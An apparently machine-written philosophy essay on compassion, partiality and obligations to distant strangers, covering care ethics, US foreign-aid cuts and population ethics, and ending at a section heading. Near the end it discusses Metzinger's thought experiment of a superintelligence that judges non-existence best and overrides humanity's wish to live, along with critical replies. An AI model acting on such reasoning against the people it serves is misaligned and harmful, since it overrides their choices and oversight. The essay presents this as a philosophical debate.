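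The dispute was also more about membership than distance. The migrants Francis defended already lived in American towns, often next door to citizens, and the Samaritan came across the wounded man on the road. Someone who thought only physical nearness mattered would side with Francis in both cases. Vance's position requires the further belief that citizenship matters more than being neighbours.

### What the heat map measured

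People who agreed with Vance's remark about inversion often pointed to a pair of heat maps from a psychology paper, which show conservatives' concern concentrated near the centre of a set of rings and liberals' near the edge. According to *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026), right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security used the maps to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families.

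The maps come from *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019). In that study, 131 Americans recruited online saw 16 rings, which ran from immediate family through friends, fellow citizens and all people to animals, plants, rocks and everything in existence. Participants divided 100 "moral units" among the rings. In a separate task, they clicked on the ring that best represented the extent of their moral circle, and the researchers made the maps from these clicks.

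A woman who clicks on the ring for all mammals is marking how far her concern extends. That ring includes her children, so her click doesn't show whether she cares more about them or about whales. The paper's caption encouraged readers to mistake the extent of concern for its strength, because it describes the maps as indicating the "highest moral allocation".

The results for the moral units are more relevant, since participants had to give less to one ring to give more to another. The more liberal they were, the more evenly they divided the units between humans and nonhumans. Waytz and colleagues saw that the fixed budget had forced this trade-off, so they ran another study in which 263 people could hand out as many units as they liked. Liberals still gave a larger share to nonhumans, but the difference was much smaller, and they gave no less to humans in total than conservatives did.

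A team led by Kyle Law tested the claim about inversion directly in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026). They used a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, four earlier online samples with 3,201 people, and a new sample of 899. Participants rated each kind of person or thing separately, so they could rate strangers above family. Liberals, like everyone else, gave their highest ratings to the people closest to them. When participants had only 100 points to share out, liberals gave slightly fewer to family and friends than conservatives did, but still put them first.

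Law told Dolan that political views typically explained only one to three percent of the variation in concern for distant targets. This finding comes from questionnaire answers, and people may spend their money differently. Still, the answers suggest that hardly anyone rejects the ordering Vance described. The political disagreement is about how much people close to us should receive before others get anything.

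### The cuts to US foreign aid

The Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid in 2025 made that disagreement a practical one. In January the president suspended most aid programmes, and in March officials announced that they would cancel 83 percent of those run by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which closed that summer. The State Department took over many of the remaining programmes. Bentham's Bulldog reports in *What Happened to Foreign Aid?* that USAID spending was 23 percent lower in 2025 than in 2024, and that commitments to future spending fell by 43 percent.

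The best-known estimate of the consequences appeared in the medical journal *The Lancet*. Researchers compared death rates in 133 countries and territories between 2001 and 2021 and concluded that USAID had prevented about 92 million deaths. They then projected the effect of ending its funding. WBHM's *Study: 14 million lives could be lost due to Trump aid cuts* gives their range as 8 to 19 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million children. The researchers assumed that funding would stop completely from 2026 and that withdrawing it would cause as many deaths as providing it had prevented. The actual cuts have been smaller.

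The estimate for the past is also doubtful. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) calculated that 79 million more people would have died over the period if death rates had stayed at their 2001 level, so the researchers were crediting USAID with more than the whole improvement. A critic pointed out that populations had aged, which would have pushed death rates up. Allowing for this raises the total to 160 million, but USAID would still account for 58 percent of it. That isn't impossible, because AIDS might have killed many more people without American-funded drugs, but it is hard to believe that one donor made so much of the difference.

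The magazine Reason had earlier objected to the statistics, arguing that the researchers adjusted for things that aid itself changes and had not committed to a list of adjustments in advance. If aid pays for clinics and clean water, for instance, adjusting for health spending and sanitation can distort the estimate of aid's effect. The same issue divided readers of *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the researchers' favour, they tried several other sets of adjustments and found no significant link between aid and deaths from injuries, which aid should hardly affect.

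The Center for Global Development (2025), a think tank, instead applied estimates of the cost of saving a life to the amount of money withdrawn. It put the loss from lower spending at 500,000 to 1,000,000 lives, and the potential loss from lower commitments at 670,000 to 1,600,000. This method assumes that officials cut effective and ineffective programmes in similar proportions and that nobody else fills the gap, though other donors are mostly cutting too. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* describes a later study of aid from all countries, which projected 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030 on current trends and 22.6 million under severe cuts. But this later study is weak confirmation, because its abstract, reprinted in *Is Elon Musk with the help of Donald Trump going to kill millions* (Ernst, 2026), describes much the same kind of statistical model as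 the first study.

Madison365's *One year on from dismantling of USAID* quotes Lee Crawfurd, a researcher at the Center for Global Development, who advised caution about the precise numbers but thought that "people will die in large numbers."

Supporters of the cuts can dispute this without denying an obligation to foreigners. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that USAID had achieved little since the Cold War and that trade and investment would help poor countries more. His argument is about how to help, and it is much more plausible for some of the agency's projects than for HIV drugs or malaria nets.

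Rubio also said that every dollar of aid should make America safer, stronger or more prosperous. There are more philosophical reasons for putting citizens first. A government spends money that it takes from its citizens by law, so it owes them a justification that it doesn't owe anyone else. Citizens also obey the same laws and support one another through taxes. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued on similar grounds that citizens owe each other a kind of equality that they don't owe outsiders, but he thought they still have a duty to help people in desperate need anywhere. Robert Goodin, a political theorist, compared states to lifeguards who each watch one stretch of beach. This arrangement saves more swimmers than having everyone watch everywhere, but it doesn't give a lifeguard a reason to ignore a drowning swimmer whose own lifeguard is missing.

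How much more would a government have to value its citizens' lives than foreigners' lives to justify the cuts? USAID managed about $35 billion a year, so a 23 percent cut saved roughly $8 billion. If the cut caused between 500,000 and 1,000,000 deaths, the government saved $8,000 to $16,000 per death. When the US Department of Transportation evaluates safety measures, it values preventing one death at more than $13 million. Even if the Center's estimate is ten times too high, officials could count an American life as worth fifty foreign ones and still find that the money did more good abroad than in a road-safety project whose benefits barely justified its cost.

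A defender of the cuts could say that weighing lives is the wrong approach, because taxpayers' money is not the government's to give away. On this view, Americans who want to help foreigners should do it with their own money. The objection would also rule out aid that most voters support. In early 2026, their representatives in Congress were considering more than twice as much money for global health as the administration had requested, according to HealthDay's *Slashed foreign aid may cost 9.4 million lives by 2030, study says* (2026). The amounts are small for taxpayers, since the Center for Global Development put the proposed cuts to global health for 2026 at about 0.2 percent of federal spending.

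The speed of the cuts raises a separate problem for people who base obligations on relationships. A woman in Uganda who has taken American-funded HIV drugs for ten years has a relationship with the United States that other distant strangers do not. The United States offered her the treatment, and she and her clinic planned around it. Even if the American government owed her nothing at the start, it may still owe her enough notice to find another supply before it stops funding the drugs.

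## What care ethics says about strangers

The Ugandan patient's claim on the United States comes from a relationship, and **care ethics** starts from such relationships. Care ethicists think moral philosophers have written too much about agreements between independent adults and too little about babies, patients and the people who look after them. They are natural defenders of close attention to the person at hand, but they disagree about what anyone owes to distant people.

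The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* traces the theory mainly to the 1980s work of two Americans, the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings. Both accused traditional moral theory of male bias.

### Gilligan on care and justice

Gilligan had worked with Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist who graded people's moral development by how far they reasoned from general principles of justice. In one of his test stories, Heinz's wife is dying, and a druggist is charging more than Heinz can pay for the only cure. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal it. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), Gilligan compared the answers of two eleven-year-olds. Jake said yes, because a life is worth more than money, and he likened the dilemma to a maths problem with humans in it. Amy thought Heinz should neither steal the drug nor let his wife die. She reasoned that if he went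 to prison, his wife might fall ill again with nobody to help her, so he should talk to the druggist or find another way to raise the money.

Amy scored lower than Jake on Kohlberg's scale, but Gilligan thought Amy was answering a different question. Jake asks whether the wife's claim to her life is stronger than the druggist's claim to his property, while Amy asks how these people can go on meeting one another's needs. Amy partly dodges the dilemma, since in Kohlberg's story the druggist has already refused to lower his price. But people in real trouble often have options they haven't tried, and a child who looks for them has learned something useful.

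Gilligan associated the voice of care with women, but when Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined 113 studies in 2000, they found only small differences between the sexes in moral reasoning. Both women and men can evidently reason in terms of care or justice, so care ethics has to be defended on its merits.

### Attention as a skill

*Caring* (Noddings, 1984) gives the most detailed account of how one person cares for another. The carer becomes absorbed in the other person and tries to take in how things are for him, which Noddings calls engrossment. Her motives then shift towards his needs, so that she feels she must act, much as she would if the needs were her own. For Noddings, the two are in a caring relation only if he also recognises that she cares for him. He need not be grateful, and a baby's delighted wriggling in the bath counts as recognition.

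Noddings describes engrossment as "feeling with" someone, but she distrusts the word "empathy" because her dictionary defined it as projecting one's own personality into the other. infed's *Nel Noddings, the ethics of care and education* reports that she later preferred "sympathy". Her example of projection is a teacher who loves mathematics and meets a boy who hates it. The teacher decides that the boy would do better if he learned to love it too, and tries to change his attitude. An attentive teacher would start from the boy's view of the subject as bleak, scary and boring, and ask what reason he could have for learning it anyway.

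The example shows why care ethicists regard attentiveness as a competence. The enthusiastic teacher means well but has misread her pupil. Noddings also imagines someone who pays a poor family's rent and buys their food without noticing that they long to be independent. Empathy may be a narrow spotlight, as Bloom says, but anyone who wants to weigh people's needs fairly must first learn what those needs are by looking closely at particular people, just as a hospital must examine each patient before it can rank them by need.

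Carers can also attend to people they don't like. Noddings describes a lunch at which a colleague she had never respected began to talk about his treatment in the wartime navy. She felt what he said he had felt, and although her professional opinion of him did not change, she could never again be completely indifferent to him. This partly answers the charge that shared feeling only reinforces existing attachments, though it helped that they were talking in person.

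Noddings answers the question of how a carer knows she has understood by saying that receiving another person's feeling is not a claim to knowledge. If my mouth hurts, I may be wrong that I have a toothache, but I can't be wrong that it hurts. The comparison is weak because the pain in my mouth is mine. If I feel a patient's despair and he is only tired, I have made a mistake about him, however sincerely I feel it. Noddings also requires the other person to recognise the care, and this gives her a better answer, because his response can show the carer that she has misunderstood him.

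In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto argues that good care requires attentiveness to needs, willingness to take responsibility for them, competence in meeting them, and responsiveness to how the recipient experiences the result. She thinks that failing to notice a need can itself be a moral fault. A kind but incompetent nurse also fails to give good care, as does a skilled one who never asks whether the treatment is helping.

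The philosopher Eva Kittay adds that whoever does this work needs help herself. Kittay's daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and will always depend on others. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay objects to theories of justice that picture society as a bargain among independent equals, because they leave out people like Sesha and the people who look after them. A caregiver can't bargain as an equal because she can't stop working while she holds out for better terms. Kittay compares what others owe the caregiver to the work of a doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby.

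Kittay also includes strangers by observing that everyone is "some mother's child". Every stranger is alive because somebody spent years caring for him, and treating him as worthless means treating that labour as worthless. A sceptic may ask why another woman's devotion to her son should create a duty for me. Kittay can answer that I too received care I could never repay, and that I should do my share to help ensure others receive it. This is a good argument, but it appeals to fairness between people who have never met, so it brings back some of the impartial thinking that care ethicists set out to replace.

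### Slote's test for wrong action

Unlike Noddings, Slote offers a formula for deciding what is right. Under the criterion Kauppinen quotes, an act is wrong if and only if it reflects a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. Slote uses it to explain why most people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone with normal empathy flinches more from pushing a man into a river than from failing to pull him out, so pushing him shows a greater lack of empathy.

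Slote answers Singer's drowning-child argument in the same way. A person with fully developed empathy responds more strongly to a child she sees drowning than to one she only knows about. Walking past the pond therefore shows a greater lack of empathy than ignoring an appeal from abroad, and breaks a stronger obligation. Slote still thinks people in rich countries ought to give something to distant strangers. But the strong version of Singer's principle demands more than even fully developed empathy would move them to give, so he considers giving that much admirable rather than obligatory.

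The criterion has an advantage over Kamm's appeal to physical distance. Slote can say that the woman on the video call must get help for the stranger because seeing him engages her empathy, however far away he is. Slote can also deny that she could weaken her obligation by closing the laptop, because closing it to escape a man's need would itself show a lack of empathy. But throwing away charity appeals unopened because they are upsetting would show the same lack of empathy, so this argument makes our obligations to distant people stronger than Slote wanted.

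Kauppinen describes a mother who feels so strongly for her daughter that she elbows other people's children aside to get her into college. If she acts wrongly by Slote's test, it must be because she feels too little empathy for the other children. We can't tell how much she ought to feel without knowing what "fully developed" empathy means.

The standard might be the empathy that most adults reach. But participants in the Italian needle experiment hardly reacted when the hand belonged to someone of another racial group. In a society where most people grow up like this, a man who left a child of another race to drown in a pond might show no less empathy than his neighbours, and by this standard he would do nothing wrong. The standard might instead be the most empathy humans can achieve. Then people who give kidneys to strangers arguably set it, and the rest of us do wrong by not donating one.

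Slote could reply that racial bias is a failure of development, caused by a bad upbringing, while responding more strongly to what we can see is part of healthy human psychology. The participants' reaction to the violet hand gives him some support, since it suggests that they had learned their bias. But bias based on appearance is harder to explain this way. People respond more warmly to big-eyed, round-faced children, and this response is so widespread that prejudice learned at home is unlikely to fully explain it. If two children are drowning, the plainer one surely has as strong a claim to be rescued as the other. Slote can't derive this from people's natural empathy, so he needs another reason to call the preference a defect.

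Kauppinen's theory would supply a standard, since it corrects empathy from a point of view that anyone could share. Parents' special concern for their own children might pass, because people everywhere can accept it. A preference for pretty children would not, and a preference for visible victims might not either. But if Slote adopted this standard, the shared point of view would determine which acts are wrong, and empathy would only help us notice and care.

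### "Starving children in Africa"

Noddings took the hardest line on distant strangers. She wrote in 1984, "I am not obliged to care for starving children in Africa." Her reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. Caring for someone is complete only when he receives the care and responds to it.
2. A person is obliged to care for someone only if the caring could be completed.
3. She could complete it with starving children in Africa only by abandoning people she is already obliged to care for.
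4. Therefore she has no obligation to care for the starving children, though she may choose to do something for them.

In the third step, Noddings meant that a woman with a family and pupils could not go to Africa to feed children without deserting them, and few people would say that she should desert them. The woman could stay at home and send money, but Noddings dismissed this as "caring about", which she considered inferior to real caring. She wrote that it is too easy to send five dollars, feel somewhat satisfied, and never learn whether the money bought food, guns or a politician's new Cadillac.

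Noddings is right that giving five dollars is not the same as caring for a child, but it doesn't follow that nobody is obliged to give it. Her argument shows at most that a donor has no duty to form a relationship with the child, and a starving child needs food far more than a relationship with a donor. The worry that the money might pay for a Cadillac instead of food is a reason to choose a charity carefully. Noddings infers a limit on whom we must help from a limit on whom we can care for, but she offers no premise to connect them.

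In *Starving Children in Africa*, Cassidy contrasts Noddings with Singer and describes care ethics as concerned with particular people to whom one is emotionally attached. This doesn't quite fit Noddings, who thinks that a complete stranger has an enormous claim on anyone he approaches. A caring person even dreads the stray teenager at her door, because she knows she can't easily turn him away. Suppose two hungry brothers leave home and only one reaches her door. On Noddings's view, she must respond to him but owes nothing to his brother, who collapsed a hundred miles away. But the first brother can tell her where the other is lying, and after that it would be bizarre to say that only one of them has a claim on her.

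Noddings's view also allows people some control over their obligations. She says that thoughtful people may deliberately limit their contacts so that they can care properly for those they have. She warns that this must not become a flight from people who need help. But a family that moves to a gated suburb may treat everyone who comes to its door with perfect kindness and still help few strangers, because hardly anyone will come.

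### Noddings's later view

Noddings later admitted that she had paid too little attention to "caring about." In a later article, *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, she accepts that people who hear of starving children in Darfur are moved to help and feel they should respond. The point of their concern is to make direct care possible where the children are. For example, a donor's money may pay a nurse to care for a child the donor will never meet.

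She still rejects Singer's standard, by which people in rich countries do wrong if they give less than 1 percent of their income to relieve the worst poverty. A family may have a child who needs expensive treatment or an elderly parent who needs a place in a care home, and she will not condemn them before she knows what they are going through. Even the family dog may need an operation. The money could save a child in Africa, but the owners took responsibility for the dog when they brought it home.

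The hospital bills are a weak objection to Singer, because he aimed his standard at people with money to spend on luxuries. The dog is a better example, and many people will sympathise with the owner. Her responsibility for the dog explains why she may not neglect it, but does not show that this responsibility outweighs a child's life. She could pay the vet this year and still give 1 percent, perhaps by taking a cheaper holiday.

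Noddings proposes that governments take on the obligation. She thinks many people would gladly pay an extra 1 percent in tax to relieve global poverty. Governments can give more steadily than families, whose circumstances change, and a tax would spare people the anguish of hearing about more suffering than they could respond to. She mentions research in which college students who took a course on social justice cared less about it afterwards, and suspects that the size of the problems overwhelmed them. The dog's owner would pay this tax too, so Noddings cannot think that the owner's tie to the dog protects that money from everyone else's needs, and her objection must be to blaming individuals.

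This large change from 1984 is sensible, but it works only if governments act. When the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025, citizens who agreed with Noddings had to decide whether the obligation returned to them. If it did not, children would die because each citizen was waiting for the government to act. If it did, those citizens would owe something much like Singer's 1 percent.

### Care through institutions

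Tronto objects to Noddings taking a relation between two people as the model for all care. People who begin with their own relationships tend to find their own families' needs the most pressing, and Tronto warns that care ethics can become an excuse for looking after one's own. She prefers to ask how a whole society distributes care: who does the work, who receives it, and who can ignore it. An office worker depends on the stranger who empties her bin at night, but may never have wondered who is looking after that woman's children. Noddings makes a similar point about professional women who pay their childcare workers badly.

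This approach applies to many distant strangers. Rich countries recruit nurses from poor ones, so a patient in London may be getting care that somebody in Manila is going without. Even if the two feel no affection for each other, we can see that hospitals and governments arranged this and could arrange it differently. The approach has less to offer people with whom we have no such connection, like the victims of an earthquake in a country that sends us neither goods nor workers.

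The philosopher Virginia Held extends care ethics to strangers. In *The Ethics of Care* (2006), she argues that care is more basic than justice, because children die without care, while many families have cared for children without being just. But she thinks justice should still be the main guide for courts and should also correct care, for instance where wives do all of it. She thinks people need only a weak caring relation with strangers, with enough concern to want their rights respected. Richer countries can build on that relation through aid and international institutions.

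Held's position is the easiest of these to accept, which makes it harder to tell apart from an impartial one. Singer could also endorse fair courts, better pay for carers and more aid. One practical difference is that care ethicists insist on asking recipients what they need. Noddings warns against assuming that another country has certain needs and taking over to meet them. An aid agency that surveys villagers before digging a well follows her advice, though Singer would recommend the survey too if it led to better wells. The two sides disagree more deeply about whether a relationship matters only for the good it does the people in it, and this disagreement is clearest when someone has to end a relationship.

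### A nurse and three patients

Suppose the only nurse on a ward at night is sitting with a man who will die within the hour. He is frightened, has no family, and has asked her to stay. Two patients in another room begin struggling to breathe, and both will probably die unless she goes to them.

An impartialist will tell the nurse to leave the dying man and help the other two. Saving even one of them would be reason enough, because the man will lose company in his last hour while each of the others may lose years. Noddings refuses to decide such conflicts by calculation, but she says that a carer attends first to whoever is in immediate danger, so she would presumably send the nurse too. Slote can agree if fully developed empathy extends to people on the other side of a wall. The nurse's empathy would be incomplete if she let two people suffocate because she could feel only for the man whose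 hand she was holding.

The views differ more about what is lost. For the impartialist, the dying man's hour of fear and loneliness counts fully but weighs less than two lives. Noddings would add that the nurse has broken off a relation in which the man was receiving her care, and that she may feel guilty even though she chose well, because everyone who cares risks guilt. Kittay and Tronto would ask why the hospital had left one nurse in charge of the ward. On their view, the managers have failed both the nurse and the man, and praising her for a hard decision may excuse their failure.

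Suppose that the other two patients are also dying, just as frightened and alone, and that nobody can save any of the three. An impartialist will want the nurse to comfort two people rather than one, or to divide the hour, unless twenty minutes each would be too short to comfort anyone. Noddings does not think the number itself gives the nurse a reason to leave. The nurse must look at the patients and respond to what she finds, and she might stay without doing wrong. Slote's criterion seems to go further and require her to stay, because leaving the man in front of her would show a greater lack of empathy than never reaching the others. That is hard to believe, since he may have her attention only because she began her round at his end of the corridor.

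In either case, Noddings would want the nurse to tell the man why she was leaving and when she hoped to be back, because a carer who can't give someone what he needs should still answer him in a way that preserves the relation. An impartialist would recommend this too, because it takes ten seconds and may calm him. If he dies before she returns, the impartialist can truthfully tell her that she has nothing to apologise for. Noddings would not call the nurse's decision a mistake either, but would understand why she wanted to apologise.

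## Compassion and people who do not yet exist

Compassion usually responds to someone's suffering. The nurse's three patients exist whatever she decides, and any of them may die frightened. But if a couple decides not to have a child, there is no child to suffer or to regret not being born. Still, the choices of parents and governments help determine who will exist and how many people there will be, and population ethics studies how to compare the results.

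*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) gives an example of how much people's reactions depend on whether someone exists yet. Jon and Mary have two children and could have a third, whose life would be well worth living but who would leave the two of them slightly worse off. A friend tells them it would be better not to. They have the child, Sally, anyway, and twenty years later the friend says at dinner that it would have been better if she had never been born. This remark sounds monstrous even though it expresses the same judgment about the same facts as his earlier advice, which sounded sensible. Part of the offence is bad manners, but the remark would still seem harsh if he had only written it in his diary. Huemer considers this a bias in favour of people who already exist. Compassion would produce the same pattern, since the friend can feel for Sally at the table but could not feel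 for her before she existed.

### Three views about creating people

On the **total view**, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, meaning happiness minus misery. Creating a happy person therefore improves the world as much as giving the same amount of happiness to people who already exist. On the **person-affecting view**, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Huemer discusses a version drawn from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who thought we should make people happy rather than create happy people. The **asymmetry** is the claim that we have a reason not to create miserable lives but no matching reason to create happy ones.

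Compassion appears to support the asymmetry. If a couple learn that any child they have will inherit a disease that kills in agony by the age of two, they can imagine the child's suffering, and compassion gives them a strong reason not to have one. If the child would be happy, compassion seems to give them no similar reason to have one, because no child is waiting to be helped by being born.

The person-affecting view has trouble explaining why the first couple should not have a child, because no child is better off if they don't. Huemer imagines a change that would slightly benefit everyone now alive and also create ten billion people who live in constant agony. Taken strictly, the person-affecting view counts this as an improvement, since the ten billion would otherwise have had no welfare. Compassion gives a better answer because it is a response to the agony itself, whether or not the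 sufferers could have been better off.

But nearly every child will suffer at some point. If her suffering counts against creating her and her happiness never counts in favour, then her parents always have a reason, for her sake, not to have her. Most defenders of the asymmetry avoid this by letting happiness make up for suffering within a life, without treating it as a reason to start the life. This view runs into trouble if the couple could have a child with a welfare of 5, a different child with a welfare of 50, or no child. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then having one must be exactly as good as having the other, but the happier life is clearly better. A defender could reply that some of these outcomes cannot be ranked precisely against one another.

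### Ten billion happy people or ten trillion

The total view avoids that puzzle, but Parfit found a troubling implication, which he called the repugnant conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), he compared a population of at least ten billion people who all have an excellent quality of life with a much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living. The total view implies that the larger population is better if it is large enough.

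Suppose welfare is measured on a scale where zero is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. In a happy world, 10 billion people live at a welfare of 80, for a total of 800 billion. In a crowded world, 10 trillion people live at 0.1, for a total of 1,000 billion. On the total view, the crowded world is better, although each person in it has one eight-hundredth of the welfare of a person in the happy world.

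Compassion gives little reason to object to the crowded world, since everyone in it has a life worth living. But on the total view, a world in which 20 billion people live at −40 would also be better, provided that another 20 trillion live at 0.1, because the total would then be 1,200 billion. An online post, *The Very Repugnant Conclusion*, calls this kind of case harder to accept. A compassionate person can object that the 20 billion are suffering and that the slight benefits to everyone else do nothing for them.

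The crowded world is hard to reject even for someone who has never accepted the total view. Huemer builds a simplified version of an argument by Parfit, which works with these numbers too:

1. Start with the happy world. Raise everyone from 80 to 81, and add 9.99 trillion people at 0.01. The original people are better off and the new ones have lives worth living, so this mixed world is better.
2. The mixed world has a total welfare of 909.9 billion, or an average of about 0.09. If everyone in it had 0.1 instead, the total and the average would both rise and welfare would be equal. That would be better again, and it is the crowded world.
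3. If one thing is better than another, which is better than a third, then it is better than the third.
4. Therefore the crowded world is better than the happy one.

The second step takes nearly everything from 10 billion people to give each of the others an extra 0.09. Someone who thinks that no number of headaches outweighs a death can reject this step on the grounds that tiny gains should not outweigh enormous losses. Huemer thinks this person is making a mistake about small quantities. Parfit later tried a chain of much smaller steps, in which each population is larger and only slightly worse off than the one before. He thought he could resist it by arguing that some populations are only imprecisely comparable. Broome, a British philosopher, regards the chain itself as a fallacy. Such chains can fail if the steps keep shrinking. If welfare falls from 80 to 60, then to 50, then to 45,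 with each drop half the previous one, it never gets below 40.

### Moral perception or trouble with large numbers

Many people still find the crowded world worse, whatever they think of the argument. Bloom complained that empathy takes little account of numbers, and Huemer thinks this reaction has the same fault. Nobody can picture ten trillion people, so we respond to how well people live in each world and hardly at all to how many there are. We also misjudge how small amounts add up. If someone could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet.

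Huemer adds that people may be imagining which world they would rather live in, and that they can easily mistake a life slightly worth living for one not worth living. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, reports that many philosophers who accept the repugnant conclusion argue similarly that we think of the excellent lives as much like our own, and so place the barely worthwhile ones too low. Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg have suggested that even privileged people in rich countries typically have lives only barely worth living. If they are right, life in the crowded world might feel much like life in a prosperous suburb.

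Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, defends the opposite answer. He compares one person suffering two years of excruciating torture with a huge number of people each feeling a minute of mild hangnail pain. Many people think that no number of hangnails could be worse than the torture. Pummer asks them to imagine four years' worth of hangnail pain, then keep doubling it up to 128 years. If a large enough number would change their minds, they should become a little less confident as it grows. Many people's confidence does not fall at all, so he infers that they would give the same answer if they could picture trillions of hangnails. He says that most of his argument also applies to the repugnant conclusion.

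We should also expect constant confidence from someone whose feelings barely respond to numbers. Pummer is probably right that people can grasp 128 years of hangnails, but that does not show that they give it the right weight. The Americans who felt only somewhat more for eight children than for one all understood the difference in number. On the other side, Vinding (2022) argues in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* that people can neglect intensity as well as number. Someone who has never been tortured may underestimate two years of torture as badly as she underestimates a trillion hangnails.

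A smaller example helps separate these explanations. Suppose a distant planet, in a universe with plenty of other people, will hold either ten people at 80 or ten thousand people at 0.1. The totals are 800 and 1,000, and ten thousand people are easy to picture because they would fit in a sports arena. If someone finds this choice much less repugnant than the original, she has some evidence that the trillions were distorting her judgment. A continued preference for the ten people needs another explanation, though she may be underrating a life at 0.1. Tännsjö argues in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020) that some instances of the conclusion do not seem repugnant at all, and that any faults in the total view have nothing to do with large numbers. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, also rejects the appeal to people's poor grasp of numbers,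 including the version based on their greater concern for single victims. That version looks even weaker now that the Rokia experiment has failed to replicate.

### Compassion taken to its limit

Schopenhauer based morality on compassion and thought that life was mostly suffering. A person who combined these views might conclude that it would be kindest for life to stop. In the 1940s the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that utilitarians should minimize avoidable suffering instead of maximizing happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, Smart (1958) replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and under Popper's principle the ruler would have a duty to use it.

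R. N. Smart of the University of London thought this plainly wicked. He observed that the principle would also permit ordinary murder, since a man's future toothaches and illnesses usually cause more suffering than a quick stab in the back. Popper had separate principles against tyranny and intolerance, and the ruler might violate those. But Smart thought that the case against tyranny depends on the misery it causes in the long run, and the weapon would leave no one alive to suffer it.

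Smart rejects the premise that only suffering counts. He thinks a utilitarian can condemn the ruler by pointing to the happiness the victims would have enjoyed. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that this leaves the total view with a similar problem. If the ruler could kill everyone in the happy world and replace them with the people of the crowded world, the total view would require him to do it. Negative utilitarianism would forbid the replacement if the new population suffered more in total than the old one. Knutsson concludes that Smart's example gives no reason to prefer the total view.

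He is right about that, but the comparison doesn't make the weapon more acceptable. The obvious complaint against the ruler is that he kills people who want to live. Compassion gives him a reason to take that complaint seriously, unless he has already decided to count their pain but not their wishes. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, revises negative utilitarianism to avoid a duty to end all sentient life, by counting frustrated needs instead of suffering. Such a theory can condemn the weapon if people need to decide for themselves whether to go on living.

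The South African philosopher David Benatar opposes creating new people, not keeping existing ones alive. His best-known argument, from *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), runs as follows:

1. Pain is bad and pleasure is good.
2. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy it.
3. The absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody exists who is deprived of it.
4. So someone who never exists avoids something bad and misses nothing in a way that is bad for her.
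5. Therefore coming into existence is always a harm.

Critics mostly reject the combination of the second and third premises. If an absence has to be good or bad for somebody, then the absence of pain is not good when there is nobody to benefit. If an absence can be good or bad for nobody in particular, then the absence of pleasure should count as bad too. Benatar replies that his premises explain judgments most people share. We are sad for people who suffer in a distant country, but when we hear of an uninhabited island, we are not sad for the happy people who might have lived there. This is true, but we would react the same way even if the empty island were a loss, because compassion responds to suffering and is a poor guide to whether missing happiness matters.

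Benatar also accepts that a life of bliss interrupted only by one pinprick would still harm the person who lived it, though very slightly. Few people would feel sorry for her or wish, for her sake, that she had never been born. Compassion therefore supports the judgment his argument starts from, but not this conclusion.

### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that is better at moral reasoning than we are and fully respects human values, including our wish to maximise happiness. It finds that living creatures almost never achieve even a neutral balance of good and bad experience, and that we regard relieving suffering as more urgent than increasing happiness. From this second finding, it infers that minimising suffering is our higher value. Since nobody can suffer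 from not existing, it concludes that non-existence would be best for all future conscious beings on the planet. It expects us to disagree, because evolution has given us an "existence bias" that makes us do almost anything to stay alive.

Metzinger wants to show that a machine could reach this conclusion through compassion, which he suggests may be a very high form of intelligence, without any fault in its goals. He does not predict that this will happen. He leaves open what the machine would do next, but he thinks humanity would immediately declare war on it.

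He concedes that his premise about how much creatures suffer might be false, and that future technology might make it false for humans by changing our brains. Nobody yet knows the balance of good and bad for all conscious life, because the evidence is poor. Benatar argues that human life is much worse than most people think, and that psychological biases make them overrate it. For farm animals, Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American livestock on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave hens in cages −8 and −7, and cattle raised for beef 6 and 2. They differed by eleven points on chickens raised for meat, which one rated 3 and the other −8.

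In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor accepts that something like existence bias may be real and that reducing suffering may matter more than creating happiness. He rejects the assumption that the machine could work out our ethics without its designers first making controversial choices. If they told it to infer our values from our behavior, it would never find that our wish to live is a bias. If they told it to work out what better informed and more consistent versions of us would want, it could resolve our inconsistencies in many ways. He also objects to measuring a life only by its experiences, since people have goals that give it meaning.

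Metzinger's own view of ethics strengthens this reply, because he denies that there are moral facts. The machine therefore cannot have discovered that the wish to go on living is wrong, only that it conflicts with other things we care about. If a woman understands that her life contains more pain than pleasure and still wants to finish her book and see her grandchildren grow up, the machine has no clear reason to call her biased.

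### Eckersley on giving machines a single ranking

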